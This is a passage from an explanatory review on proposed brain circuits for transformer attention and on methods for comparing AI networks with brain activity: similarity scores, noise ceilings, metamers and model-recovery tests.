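- One set of thalamic fibres is dense and focused and ends mainly in layer 4 and lower layer 3, which suits queries. Another set is diffuse and ends mainly in layers 1 and 5a, which suits keys and values.
- Single cells in the thalamus combine signals from different cortical areas.

None of these experiments identified a query or a key. They show that cells can do something like each step, but the assumption that the steps form one operation comes from the model.

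Other parts of the model have no such support. The key of "river" has to appear in every macrocolumn, so the same weights must recur n times across the cortical surface. Convolutional networks raise the same weight-sharing problem, and Granier and Senn can only suggest that inborn wiring and learning together might make the copies similar enough. The circuit also needs all tokens at the same time, whereas speech arrives word by word. Granier and Senn suggest that waves of activity travelling through the thalamus might keep earlier input available.

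Learning is the least developed part of Granier and Senn's proposal. They derived how each weight should change to reduce the output error, but the formulas for the query and key weights require signals from many microcolumns at once. To get a rule that a single synapse might follow, they had to drop the division in step 2 and give each microcolumn its own weights. The rule therefore applies to a simpler circuit than the one they matched to the anatomy, and it still needs an error signal sent back from the output. They do not specify the cellular mechanism.

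A computer version can at least learn a task. In *Implementation of a Cortico-Thalamic Transformer for understanding Language Processing*, Granier, Babu Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this design, with four layers and six heads, to translate English into German. It scored 25.29 on BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. They describe this score as short of the state of the art. They would have to train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same sentences to find out whether the cortical wiring helps or hurts. They plan to compare the network's internal activity with human brain recordings.

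A further difficulty is that thalamic fibres may supply only 10–15% of the synapses on the cortical cells that receive them, a point König and Negrello (2026) make in *The neuroscience of transformers*, though not with this model in mind. In Granier and Senn's main circuit, the thalamus supplies the queries, keys and values, but they allow that connections between cortical areas, which end in similar layers, could contribute to all three.

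### Storing tokens in synapses

Linear attention also lets the network save memory by storing past tokens in a table of connection strengths. For each token, the network multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key and adds the products to the table. After "river" and "bank", the table has the rows (8, 4) and (0, 4). Multiplying it by the query (1, 1) gives (12, 4), and dividing by the total score of 4 gives (3, 1), as in the cortical circuit. The table has four entries however many tokens the network has processed.

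Irie and Gershman review such networks, called fast weight programmers, and interpret the table as synapses that change during use and so serve as short-term memory. In a conventional recurrent network, the weights stay fixed after training, so only the activity carries short-term memory.

The hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories and for navigation, is a natural place to look for such a mechanism. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, started from an existing model of it, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. The model moves through a space and predicts what it will encounter next. If it sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west, it should predict the cat. It stores each combination of place and observation as a pattern p in fast-changing synapses.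 A query q then retrieves

Σ_τ (q · p_τ) p_τ,

which is every stored pattern weighted by its match to the query. This is attention without the softmax. The equivalence holds for a single step of retrieval, whereas the original model repeats the step and applies a nonlinear function each time.

They then trained a modified transformer on the same task. Its queries and keys came only from the current and past positions, its values came only from observations, and a recurrent network updated the position after each move. Some position units came to resemble grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced locations. These units belong to the recurrent network, which ordinary transformers lack, so the resemblance provides little evidence about attention.

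The units that compute the softmax are more relevant. They resembled place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, and they changed their preferred locations at random in each new environment. Real place cells don't change entirely at random, and Whittington and colleagues suggest that a second group of hippocampal cells explains the non-random part. They base their case on the mathematical relationship rather than this resemblance.

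The hippocampus cannot be where the brain computes attention for language, since patients with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech. Whittington and colleagues accept this and suggest that the cortex may have a short-term equivalent of the hippocampus's memory cells.

*Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) assigns the division to astrocytes, which are non-neuronal cells that wrap around synapses. A single human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million synapses. In the proposed network's writing phase, synapses between neurons build up the table of keys and values, and connections from neurons to the astrocyte build up a running sum of the keys. In the reading phase, the query passes through the table, the astrocyte's calcium level settles at a value proportional to the divisor, and the astrocyte scales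 down the synapses accordingly.

This network can also approximate the softmax. Its middle neurons apply a function φ, such as random connections followed by a cosine, for which φ(q) · φ(k) is close to exp(q · k). The approximation is good when the middle layer has five to ten times as many neurons as there are numbers in the token's list. Kozachkov and colleagues copied weights from a trained language transformer into the network and fed it the first 200 words of their abstract. With enough middle neurons, the simulated astrocyte closely followed the softmax divisor. This test confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real astrocytes.

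The main doubt is whether the connection from neurons to astrocytes can change fast enough. Astrocytes can respond to neurons within a few hundred milliseconds, but nobody has observed this connection changing in under a second, the time a speaker takes to say two or three words. Kozachkov and colleagues suspect that current calcium imaging may be too limited to detect such fast changes.

### Columns in the language areas

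*Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (Garavaglia and Giunti, 2026) proposes a circuit for the posterior temporal cortex, the region around Wernicke's area that people need for understanding language. In this proposal, neurons preserve the organisation of an attention head, in which some signals set the strength of the connections that carry others, but not necessarily its exact arithmetic.

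In this circuit, pyramidal cells carry the query to a second group of cells. Inhibitory cells carry the key and act on the ends of the query cells' output fibres, controlling how much transmitter the fibres release. A third group, also pyramidal, carries the value. Its activity prompts the receiving cells to grow new dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which synapses form, and the second group then connects to the receiving cells through these spines.

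This inhibition weakens a connection, so a strongly active key cell would lower the score unless the brain codes keys in reverse. The circuit also does not yet include cells to compute the softmax. Experiments have shown that local release of the transmitter glutamate can make young cortical neurons quickly grow working spines, but Garavaglia and Giunti leave open whether this is fast enough for language. They also say that whether the required organisation exists is an open empirical question.

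The proposal does make one anatomical prediction, that the main fibre bundle between the temporal and frontal regions should contain more fibres running from temporal to frontal than back. If the temporal region holds the attention heads of all N layers and the frontal region does the rest of the processing, signals cross to the frontal region N times but return only N − 1 times, because the last layer's output goes elsewhere. For 12 layers the predicted ratio is only 12 to 11, and many other theories could also explain such a small imbalance.

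| Proposal | What holds earlier tokens | What does the dividing | Least supported part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granier and Senn | Activity in the thalamus | Inhibitory cells in the upper cortical layers | Identical weights in every macrocolumn |
| Whittington and colleagues | Fast-changing hippocampal synapses | Nothing in the older model; competing memory cells in the transformer version | An equivalent in the cortex for language |
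| Kozachkov and colleagues | Synapses between neurons and onto astrocytes | Calcium in astrocytes | Changes onto astrocytes in under a second |
| Garavaglia and Giunti | Inhibitory cells and new dendritic spines | Not yet specified | Spine growth at the speed of speech |

### From "could" to "does"

All four proposals show, to different degrees, that brain tissue could compute something like attention. But a possible circuit for a given operation is usually easy to find, because networks of neurons can approximate a vast range of functions. Kozachkov and colleagues present their network's ability to approximate any transformer as a strength, but this flexibility also means that the network rules out little about what the brain computes. They also built a version without astrocytes, in which an inhibitory neuron performs the division, and suggest that different brain areas may use different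 circuits.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, draw the same distinction. They argue that transformers are the only architecture so far shown to do a particular kind of input-dependent processing. They conjecture that if the language areas do it too, a transformer-like organisation is probably responsible. This is a reason to investigate, but its strength depends on how thoroughly people have looked for other architectures that can do the same processing.

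Granier and Senn's circuit is more constrained than the others, since each step has to fit a known cell type and its connections. But even a close fit to anatomy can be ambiguous, and König and Negrello use much of the same anatomy while assigning the roles differently. In Granier and Senn's circuit, the top layer of the cortex receives keys, whereas in König and Negrello's it receives queries, in the form of feedback about the current task from higher areas, and sideways connections between columns carry the keys. König and Negrello also place the heads in groups of cells within each column, not in separate areas. The multiplication can't show which assignment of keys and queries is right, because q · k equals k · q.

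A recording could distinguish Granier and Senn's circuit from König and Negrello's account. If each whisker counts as one token, moving one whisker changes one key, which Granier and Senn's circuit delivers to one microcolumn in each of the 33 macrocolumns. Imaging the incoming fibres in the top layer should then show a change at one spot per macrocolumn. On König and Negrello's account, the signal in that layer should follow the animal's task and be much the same across neighbouring columns.

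Silencing inhibitory cells would distinguish between other pairs of proposed circuits. In Granier and Senn's circuit, these cells only divide by the total. Without them, the example output rises from (3, 1) to (12, 4), so "river" still counts three times as much as "bank". In Garavaglia and Giunti's circuit, the inhibitory cells carry the keys, so silencing them should erase the difference between the tokens. The experimenter would have to weaken inhibition only slightly to avoid a general rise in firing like the one in Ito and colleagues' simulated cortex. Researchers can't silence chosen cell types in human language areas, so this test needs an animal with a comparable circuit.

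Silencing the thalamus at the right moment could show whether a circuit stores earlier tokens in neural activity or in synapses. Suppose an animal must use one item to interpret the next. If researchers briefly silence the relevant part of the thalamus between the two items, Granier and Senn's circuit should lose the first, unless another area can restore it. A circuit that stores tokens in synapses should keep it. Kozachkov and colleagues propose silencing hippocampal astrocytes and checking whether the hippocampus still resembles a transformer trained on the same task. An unchanged resemblance would be evidence against their hypothesis, but a reduced one would be only weak support for it, because silencing astrocytes may disrupt much else.

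*Higher-order thalamic bursts are drivers of attention control* reports a causal experiment in which electrically stimulating the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, made macaques better at detecting targets and synchronised the firing of cortical neurons. This shows that the thalamus helps to control attention in the everyday sense of selecting some stimuli over others. A transformer's attention is a specific calculation with queries, keys and values, and stimulating the pulvinar doesn't show whether the cortex performs it.

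## Comparing inputs, outputs and internal activity

In most comparisons between brains and AI networks, researchers show both systems the same pictures or text and compare the signals, without silencing cells or changing connections. They can compare the circuits' inputs, their outputs, or the activity in between. "Brain-like" can refer to any of the three, and two systems that agree on one may differ on the others.

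### What enters the circuit

People hear speech one word after another and see a continuous moving scene, but many networks receive their whole input at once. Ohmae and Ohmae point out that the standard networks for analysing video take in all the frames of a clip together and process them in a single pass. They count this as a mismatch with the brain, even when a person and the network are given the same clip.

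With text, the mismatch can be smaller than it looks. In language models like those behind ChatGPT, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so the network computes the same result for the fifth word whether it receives the text whole or word by word. Its memory still differs from a listener's, because it has exact access to every earlier word. Other transformers attend in both directions. In "the bank of the river", such a network can use "river" to interpret "bank", while a listener who has only heard "the bank" has to wait.

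Vision researchers comparing brains with AI networks have to choose between still images and moving scenes. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with the brain activity of ten people watching three-second videos, measured with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. Video networks received the whole clip. Image networks processed each frame separately, and the researchers averaged their activity over time. This average would be the same if the clip ran backwards, so it cannot distinguish a door opening from a door closing. Some image networks still scored close to the best video networks, probably because the scans reflected what the clips showed more than the order in which things happened.

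Order matters more for the areas that process motion. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* describes a recurrent network that learned to predict its upcoming input. The network developed responses like those in several visual areas, including the sensitivity to overall motion that emerges along the pathway to area MT, which processes motion.

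### Why activity is not evidence about one part

Internal activity depends on the architecture, the weights and the input. For example, the two linear networks that compute y = 6x differ in internal activity only because their weights differ.

The input can also make different circuits look alike. Suppose half the pictures in an experiment show bright beaches and half show dark forests. Any two systems with units that respond to brightness will separate the beaches from the forests, however different their wiring. Natural scenes contain many such regularities. Höfling and colleagues suggest that moderate similarity scores may largely reflect general-purpose visual features suited to these regularities, rather than how the brain solves a task.

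A researcher who finds similar activity in a network and a brain area can't attribute the similarity to the architecture or to learning without comparing networks that differ only in that factor.

### Three similarity scores

Nobody knows which unit of a network should correspond to which neuron, and the numbers of units and neurons differ. Researchers therefore use similarity scores, which summarise how alike two systems are in their responses to the same stimuli.

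Linear predictivity measures how well weighted sums of the network's activity predict the recordings. For a stimulus x, let z(x) be the list of activities in one layer and y(x) the recorded responses. The prediction is

ŷ(x) = W · z(x) + b,

where W and b are chosen to minimise

Σ (y(x) − ŷ(x))² + α · ‖W‖²

over a training set of stimuli. The last term penalises large weights, which reduces the risk of fitting noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new stimuli. (Some studies report the share of variance explained instead.) The mapping W is a large trained model in its own right. In Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, it had 230 million weights on average.

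Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, needs no fitting. It takes the responses r to each pair of stimuli i and j, measures how far apart they are within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances:

D(i, j) = ‖r_i − r_j‖  and  RSA = correlation of D_A with D_B over all pairs.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from two tables, X and Y, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. After subtracting each unit's average, its linear version is

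CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how far one unit of X and one unit of Y rise and fall together across the stimuli. The denominator scales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents these scores alongside stricter ones, such as soft matching, which pairs individual units and averages the correlations between partners.

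### A rotated system and a stretched one

Suppose system A has two units and responds to three stimuli with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Its first unit responds only to the second stimulus, and its second unit only to the third. System B's responses are the same three points rotated by 45 degrees: (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (−1.41, 1.41). A negative number means activity below the resting level. Both of B's units respond to the second and third stimuli.

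In A, the first response is 1 away from the second and 2 away from the third, and the second and third are √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 apart. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so B has the same three distances and RSA is exactly 1. Linear CKA is also 1. Linear predictivity is 1 too, because a weighted sum can undo a rotation.

Now let system C be a copy of A whose first unit responds four times as strongly, which gives (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). The distances become 4, 2 and 4.47, and the scores disagree:

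| Score | A and B (rotated) | A and C (one unit stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | 1 | 1 |
| RSA | 1 | −0.16 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.64 |
| Soft matching | 0.81 | 1 |

The RSA values hold for straight-line distances. Wu and colleagues, like many researchers, instead use 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns. That measure can change under rotation, and it is useless for systems of two units, where the correlation between any two patterns is 1, −1 or undefined.

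The difference between A and B does not affect what information a later stage can get from them by taking weighted sums. It does matter when an experimenter silences a single unit. Silencing one unit of A stops the system from responding to one stimulus but leaves its response to the other normal, while silencing one unit of B disturbs the responses to both. An RSA score of 1 does not rule out this difference.

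### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model cannot predict a recording exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest score that such a model could reach. Let S be the variance of a neuron's true responses across stimuli, N the variance of the noise in one presentation, and n the number of presentations that the researcher averages. For linear predictivity, the ceiling is

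√( S / (S + N/n) ).

If S is 1 and N is 4, a perfect model reaches a correlation of 0.45 with a single presentation and 0.87 with twelve. Researchers usually divide the raw score by this ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.36 with a single presentation becomes 0.8.

Ceilings vary greatly between recording methods. Gokce and colleagues list average ceilings from 0.30, for a set of recordings from electrodes on the human scalp, to 0.98, for a set from electrodes inside monkeys' brains. Dividing by a low ceiling magnifies any error in estimating that ceiling.

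Another reference is how well one brain predicts another. Höfling and colleagues calculated this in two ways, using one person's activity to predict another's and using the average activity of nine people to predict the tenth's. The averaged reference is much higher, because averaging removes noise. In linear predictivity, the best networks equalled or beat the person-to-person reference in almost every visual area, though they showed no such sign of saturation in RSA. A network can reach the person-to-person reference without matching the brain completely, because its activity is free of measurement noise and a second person's scan is not.

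### Predicting the visual cortex

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last main stage of the pathway that recognises objects. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 IT sites in monkeys viewing 5,760 pictures. The pictures showed objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and planes, in varied positions, sizes and poses against unrelated backgrounds.

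The team then tested almost 6,000 small convolutional networks on the same pictures. Networks that categorised the objects better also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks picked at random and 0.78 among networks selected for categorisation without using neural data. The weights were drawn at random, so the networks differed only in their architecture and in the ranges the weights were drawn from. This makes the result better evidence about architecture than a ranking of modern networks, which also differ in data and objective.

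They next built a four-layer network that categorised the objects as accurately as was possible from the recorded IT activity. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the non-noise variance in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted responses in V4, the area that feeds IT. A hypothetical predictor given every picture's category predicted IT responses significantly less well, so the network had captured more than the categories.

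*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned such comparisons into a benchmark and examined whether newer networks were becoming more or less brain-like. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* (Anand, Sen and Roy, 2021) gave an early warning that more accurate networks may not be more brain-like. It used a small neural network instead of weighted sums to predict activity in V4 and IT from eight image networks. AlexNet, the least accurate at labelling images (57%), gave the lowest prediction error (0.226), while ResNet50 (75%) gave the highest (0.290). Eight networks are too few to establish a trend, but larger studies have since examined the question.

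### Does better recognition still bring better predictions?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that improvements in AI no longer produce better models of biology. On Brain-Score's recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the best networks' scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where they explained roughly half the neural variance. Scores fell among more accurate networks.

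The same reversal appeared in recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. The test covered hundreds of networks from a public library that spans a decade of computer vision. Of these, 111 had human-level accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture, and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, architecture nor training data explained which ones matched IT better. The trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not the average network.

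Gokce and colleagues found a plateau instead of a fall. They tested more than 600 networks on eight datasets of responses to still images, from electrodes in monkeys and from human brain scans and scalp recordings. They fitted the scores with the curve

S = E − A · (X + 10^λ)^(−α),

where X is the amount of training data, computation or network size, E is the plateau, and A, λ and α set how quickly the score approaches it. Scores levelled off in every dataset. More training images helped more than a larger network. Networks that had learned from labelled photographs scored higher the more accurate they were, with ever smaller gains at the top.

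The two studies measured different things. Gokce and colleagues averaged over many visual areas in their analysis of accuracy, which can hide a decline in IT. They also varied training in a controlled way across their main set of networks, whereas the library Linsley and colleagues used reflects years of unrelated engineering changes. The evidence for a plateau comes from a wider range of recordings, so a plateau is the safer conclusion. Either way, further gains in image recognition now bring little or no improvement in predicting activity in the visual cortex.

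The plateau also limits what a high score shows about architecture. Architecture made a large difference when networks had little training. CORnet-S, a recurrent network whose design follows the visual areas, scored well, while transformers lagged behind. With enough training, the gaps narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Two networks with the same high score may therefore have very different architectures.

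Scores also depend on the recordings. The number of recorded responses used to fit the mapping had a larger effect than any other factor that Gokce and colleagues varied. A network's score can therefore rise without any change to the network, and scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

Some training methods do raise scores. When Gokce and colleagues trained a small transformer further on brain recordings, its average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its labelling accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Linsley and colleagues report that networks match IT significantly better after being trained to rely on the same parts of a picture as people.

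### Similar scores, different insides

In the video study by Höfling and colleagues, V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored highest. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, scored nearly as high. These networks differ in architecture, training data and objective.

The team then set a stricter test than matching one area at a time. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex (V1) predicts another person's V1 well and other areas to varying degrees, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A good model of V1 should have the same profile. No network matched the profile as closely as people match each other, and the V-JEPA networks did poorly for most areas despite their high scores. A network that predicts V1 and much later areas equally well is doubtful as a model of V1, though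 it is still useful for prediction.

A network can also predict neurons well while its intermediate stages work differently from the brain's. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined a network that learned to predict the responses of mouse visual cortex to videos, using the MICrONS recordings. Its predictions correlate with the recordings at about 0.7 after noise correction. The team showed it moving gratings and dot patterns and analysed its units as a physiologist would analyse neurons. Some units in the early layers stayed strongly active whatever the pattern or direction, which nothing in the retina does. The recurrent stage was the most similar to V1. The last stages reached their accuracy by combining many specialised features, which the team considers biologically implausible.

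### Choices and errors

The simplest output test compares decisions. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because two systems can each get 80% of pictures right and fail on different ones. A better measure asks whether they are right and wrong on the same pictures, and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two systems with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors are both right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

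Linsley and colleagues cite work by Robert Geirhos and others as evidence that networks' errors have become more like people's as accuracy has improved. Some of this agreement comes from the pictures, because a blurred or half-hidden object is hard for any system. Shared errors therefore don't by themselves show that networks and people process images in the same way.

Systems that make similar decisions can also rely on different evidence. Linsley and colleagues built an online game, ClickMe, in which people highlight the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. They compared the resulting maps with maps of the pixels that most influence a network's decision. Agreement rose with network accuracy at first, and the network that agreed best captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Agreement then dropped steeply in more accurate networks, some of which relied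 on backgrounds or even watermarks. The human maps show what people believe is important, which may not be exactly what their visual system uses, but the maps were highly consistent across people.

### Images that match only for the network

Model metamers are a stricter test of a circuit's mapping. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system responds to in the same way. For example, if a stage adds two pixel values and passes on only the total, the inputs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both give 4, so no later stage can distinguish them.

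Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this idea to find out what networks disregard. They recorded a network's activity at one stage for a natural picture. Then, keeping the weights fixed, they changed random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. They kept the resulting image only if its activity matched the original's far more closely than the activity for random pairs of pictures matches, and if the network gave both images the same label. If the network disregards the same things as people, people should still recognise the object in the new image.

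Participants sorted natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from early network stages but were close to chance (about 6%) on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in these experiments. Four of the first five ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th at the time on a benchmark of predicting neural responses, so even networks that predicted neural responses well failed. Two networks that recognise spoken words also failed a test in which listeners chose from 793 words.

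The team looked for the cause by changing how networks learn:

- Networks that learned without labels did about as badly at the final stages.
- Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help.
- Adversarial training did help. It exposes a network to tiny changes in a picture, chosen to make it give the wrong label, and teaches it to give the right one. Metamers from late stages became more recognisable, but remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

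Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. The information a network ignores therefore depends partly on the particular network, not only on the task.

The metamer test finds only differences that people notice but a network doesn't respond to. Adversarial examples, the tiny changes used in adversarial training, are the reverse case because people don't notice them but they change the network's answer. A network that passed the metamer test could still fail on adversarial examples.

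The metamer results rule out the claim that a network and the visual system share an input-output mapping for all images. Such a mapping covers every possible input, and Feather's team compared responses to images of any kind. One could object that noise-like images are an unfair test, because no network meets them in training. A network might agree with people on every photograph and go wrong only on images that never occur in nature, so the narrower claim that the two share a mapping for natural photographs may still hold.

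## Can similarity scores identify the right model?

Researchers often use similarity scores to choose between models of a brain area, then draw conclusions about the area from the design of the highest-scoring model. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, give two examples. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and others argued that object recognition in the visual cortex depends on feedback loops, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better. In 2021 Soma Nonaka and others stressed the importance of feedforward connections, which run only from input to output, because purely feedforward networks scored highest on a different measure.

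This reasoning works only if the model with the right design scores highest. Identifiability is whether a measurement can single out the true model among its rivals. Researchers cannot check this on a brain because nobody knows its design in enough detail. A model-recovery test therefore replaces the brain with an artificial network of known design. The researcher computes the usual scores for several candidates, one of which has the right design, and sees whether that one scores highest.

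### Six networks in place of the brain

Han and colleagues ran an early test of this kind because networks with very different designs had scored almost the same on Brain-Score's monkey recordings. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Only V1 had clear top scorers, a family of networks whose first stage copies known properties of V1. The similar scores elsewhere could mean that the networks were equally good models, or that the score could not distinguish them.

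The team used six architectures. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, CORnet-S is recurrent, and ViT-B/32 is an image transformer. MLP-Mixer alternates fully connected layers across image patches and across features, without convolution or attention. Each network served in turn as the target, in place of the brain, and all six were candidates. The matching candidate had the target's architecture and training data but different starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, whose matching candidate was an exact copy of the target.

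The conditions were much easier than in a real experiment. The targets had no noise, and the right architecture was always among the candidates. The team sampled 3,000 units from each target layer but estimated that the coverage of real recordings would correspond to between 1 and 200 units.

With linear predictivity, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a different architecture scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, so a researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has loops. For other layers, the right architecture scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. With CKA, the right architecture scored highest for every target. Some other architectures scored nearly as high, but the margin grew when the team included all the target's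 units.

To measure how clearly a score favours the right model, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (s_match − s_other) / (s_match + s_other),

where s_match is the score of the matching architecture and s_other is the average score of the rest. An index of 0 means that the right model scores no better than the average rival. Because the formula uses an average, a positive index doesn't guarantee that the right model wins. If the match scores 0.80, one rival scores 0.85 and the other four score 0.50, the average rival scores 0.57 and the index is 0.17, but the wrong model still comes first. The index generally rose with depth, so later layers were easier to identify.

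### Convolution or attention?

Because neuroscientists rarely expect a candidate model to match the brain in every detail, they are more likely to ask whether a brain area works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can answer this kind of question by comparing 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with two convolutional targets (VGG13 and ResNet34) and one transformer target (ViT-L/16). They left each target's own architecture out of the candidates.

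The scores of the two families overlapped in almost all layers. With CKA, the difference between the family averages was not statistically significant in one layer of VGG13, seven of ResNet34 and seven of ViT-L/16. With linear predictivity, the numbers were three, six and one. Even where the difference was significant, the overlap means that someone who compares one transformer with one convolutional network could easily get the wrong answer, depending on which two they pick.

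AlexNet also predicted recordings from monkey brains about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better, and the same was true of other networks. The comparison is rough because brain recordings and AlexNet layers are different kinds of data. But if a true match scores no higher than current models already score on the brain, a better model of the brain has little room to score higher.

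Han and colleagues also read their results optimistically, as showing that both scores identified the architecture reasonably well in ideal conditions. They expect identification to improve with more natural images and more recorded neurons. They also think anatomists and physiologists will have to test architecture separately, with little guidance from the scores.

### Millions of simulated choices

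Real data are noisy, so a realistic recovery test needs a similar amount of noise. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) achieved this with human behaviour, which is easier to simulate than neural recordings. It used about 4.5 million choices from a public dataset covering 1,854 objects, in which people see three photographs and choose the odd one out.

A network can make the same choices if its activity determines how similar two pictures are. Let S_ab be the similarity of pictures a and b. The probability of choosing c as the odd one out is

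P(c) = exp(S_ab / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)],

where T sets how random the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, 1 for a cat and a hammer, and 0 for a dog and a hammer. With T = 1, the network picks the hammer 67% of the time, and with T = 2 only 51% of the time. Avitan and Golan set T for each network so that its choices were as variable as people's. A single person agrees with the majority of others on 67.8% of trials.

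They first fitted 20 networks to the human choices by training a table of weights, W, that transforms each network's activity before the similarities are computed. They then had one fitted network generate artificial choices and trained a new W for each of the 20 networks on those choices. They picked the network that best predicted further choices about pictures not used in the fitting. They repeated this 30 times per network at each of 18 dataset sizes, which gave 600 runs per size.

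Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time. With a few thousand choices, the test found the right network less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000 it did so less than half the time. With 4.2 million choices, it was right less than 80% of the time, and accuracy had levelled off. Adding ten more networks reduced accuracy to about 70%.

The test did not do much better on broader questions. It identified whether the network had learned with labels, without labels or from captions 73.7% of the time, and whether it was convolutional or a transformer 70.3% of the time. When the test picked the wrong model, it most often picked a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, so a researcher could repeat the experiment and get the same wrong answer.

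These figures apply to this set of networks and this task. Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be larger or smaller for neural recordings, which give many continuous values for each picture instead of one choice out of three. Comparing models with a real brain is also harder because the true model is never among the candidates.

### Why flexible fitting hides the right answer

Much of the trouble comes from the table W. For a layer of 1,000 units, a full table has a million adjustable numbers. A simpler version with one strength per unit has 1,000, and using the network's activity unchanged leaves none to adjust.

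Fitting can remove the differences between models, as the toy systems from the discussion of similarity scores show. System B was a rotated copy of A, and C was a copy of A with one unit stretched fourfold. If the fit can change the strength of each unit, A and C become the same model. If the fit uses a full table, B becomes the same model too. Data from A then fit all three equally well, so no amount of data can identify A as the source.

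In Avitan and Golan's simulations, every increase in flexibility improved the prediction of human choices and made the right network harder to recover. With the full table, several networks came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others. Limiting every network to 500 dimensions, which gave them all the same number of adjustable values, did not help.

The networks that changed most when fitted to human choices were the hardest to recover, and other networks sometimes predicted their choices better than they did. This may be because the fitting procedure penalises large departures from a network's original activity. The right network then has to learn a large change again despite the penalty, while a network that resembled people from the start needs only a small one.

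Dropping the fit is not a good solution either, because the networks then predict human choices much less well. People also differ from each other, so some adjustment is reasonable even for a good model.

### Equal scores from differently organised units

RSA and CKA need no fitting, but they can miss differences in how individual units respond. In a table of responses with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, both scores depend on how the rows relate to each other, which determines what a later stage can read out from the activity. Researchers call this the decoding view. The encoding view compares the columns, which show how each unit responds across the pictures.

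Two systems can have the same distances between their responses to stimuli (the rows) but different distances between their units (the columns). In systems A and B, the distances between the responses to the three stimuli are identical. But A's two units have responses (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are 2.24 apart, while B's have responses (0, 0.71, −1.41) and (0, 0.71, 1.41), which are 2.83 apart.

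Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced this kind of difference by training small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits in two ways. They studied a layer of 800 units. Twenty networks were trained only to classify. Another twenty were also trained to make units with the same preferred digit respond alike, so the units formed clusters that each specialised in one digit. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

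To compare the columns, the team used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It takes the distances between units within each network and looks for the matching of units that makes the two sets of distances agree best. The team rescaled the remaining disagreement so that 1 means identical organisation. The table gives each group's similarity to the ordinary networks. (Procrustes similarity rotates one set of responses to fit the other and measures how well they match.)

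| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

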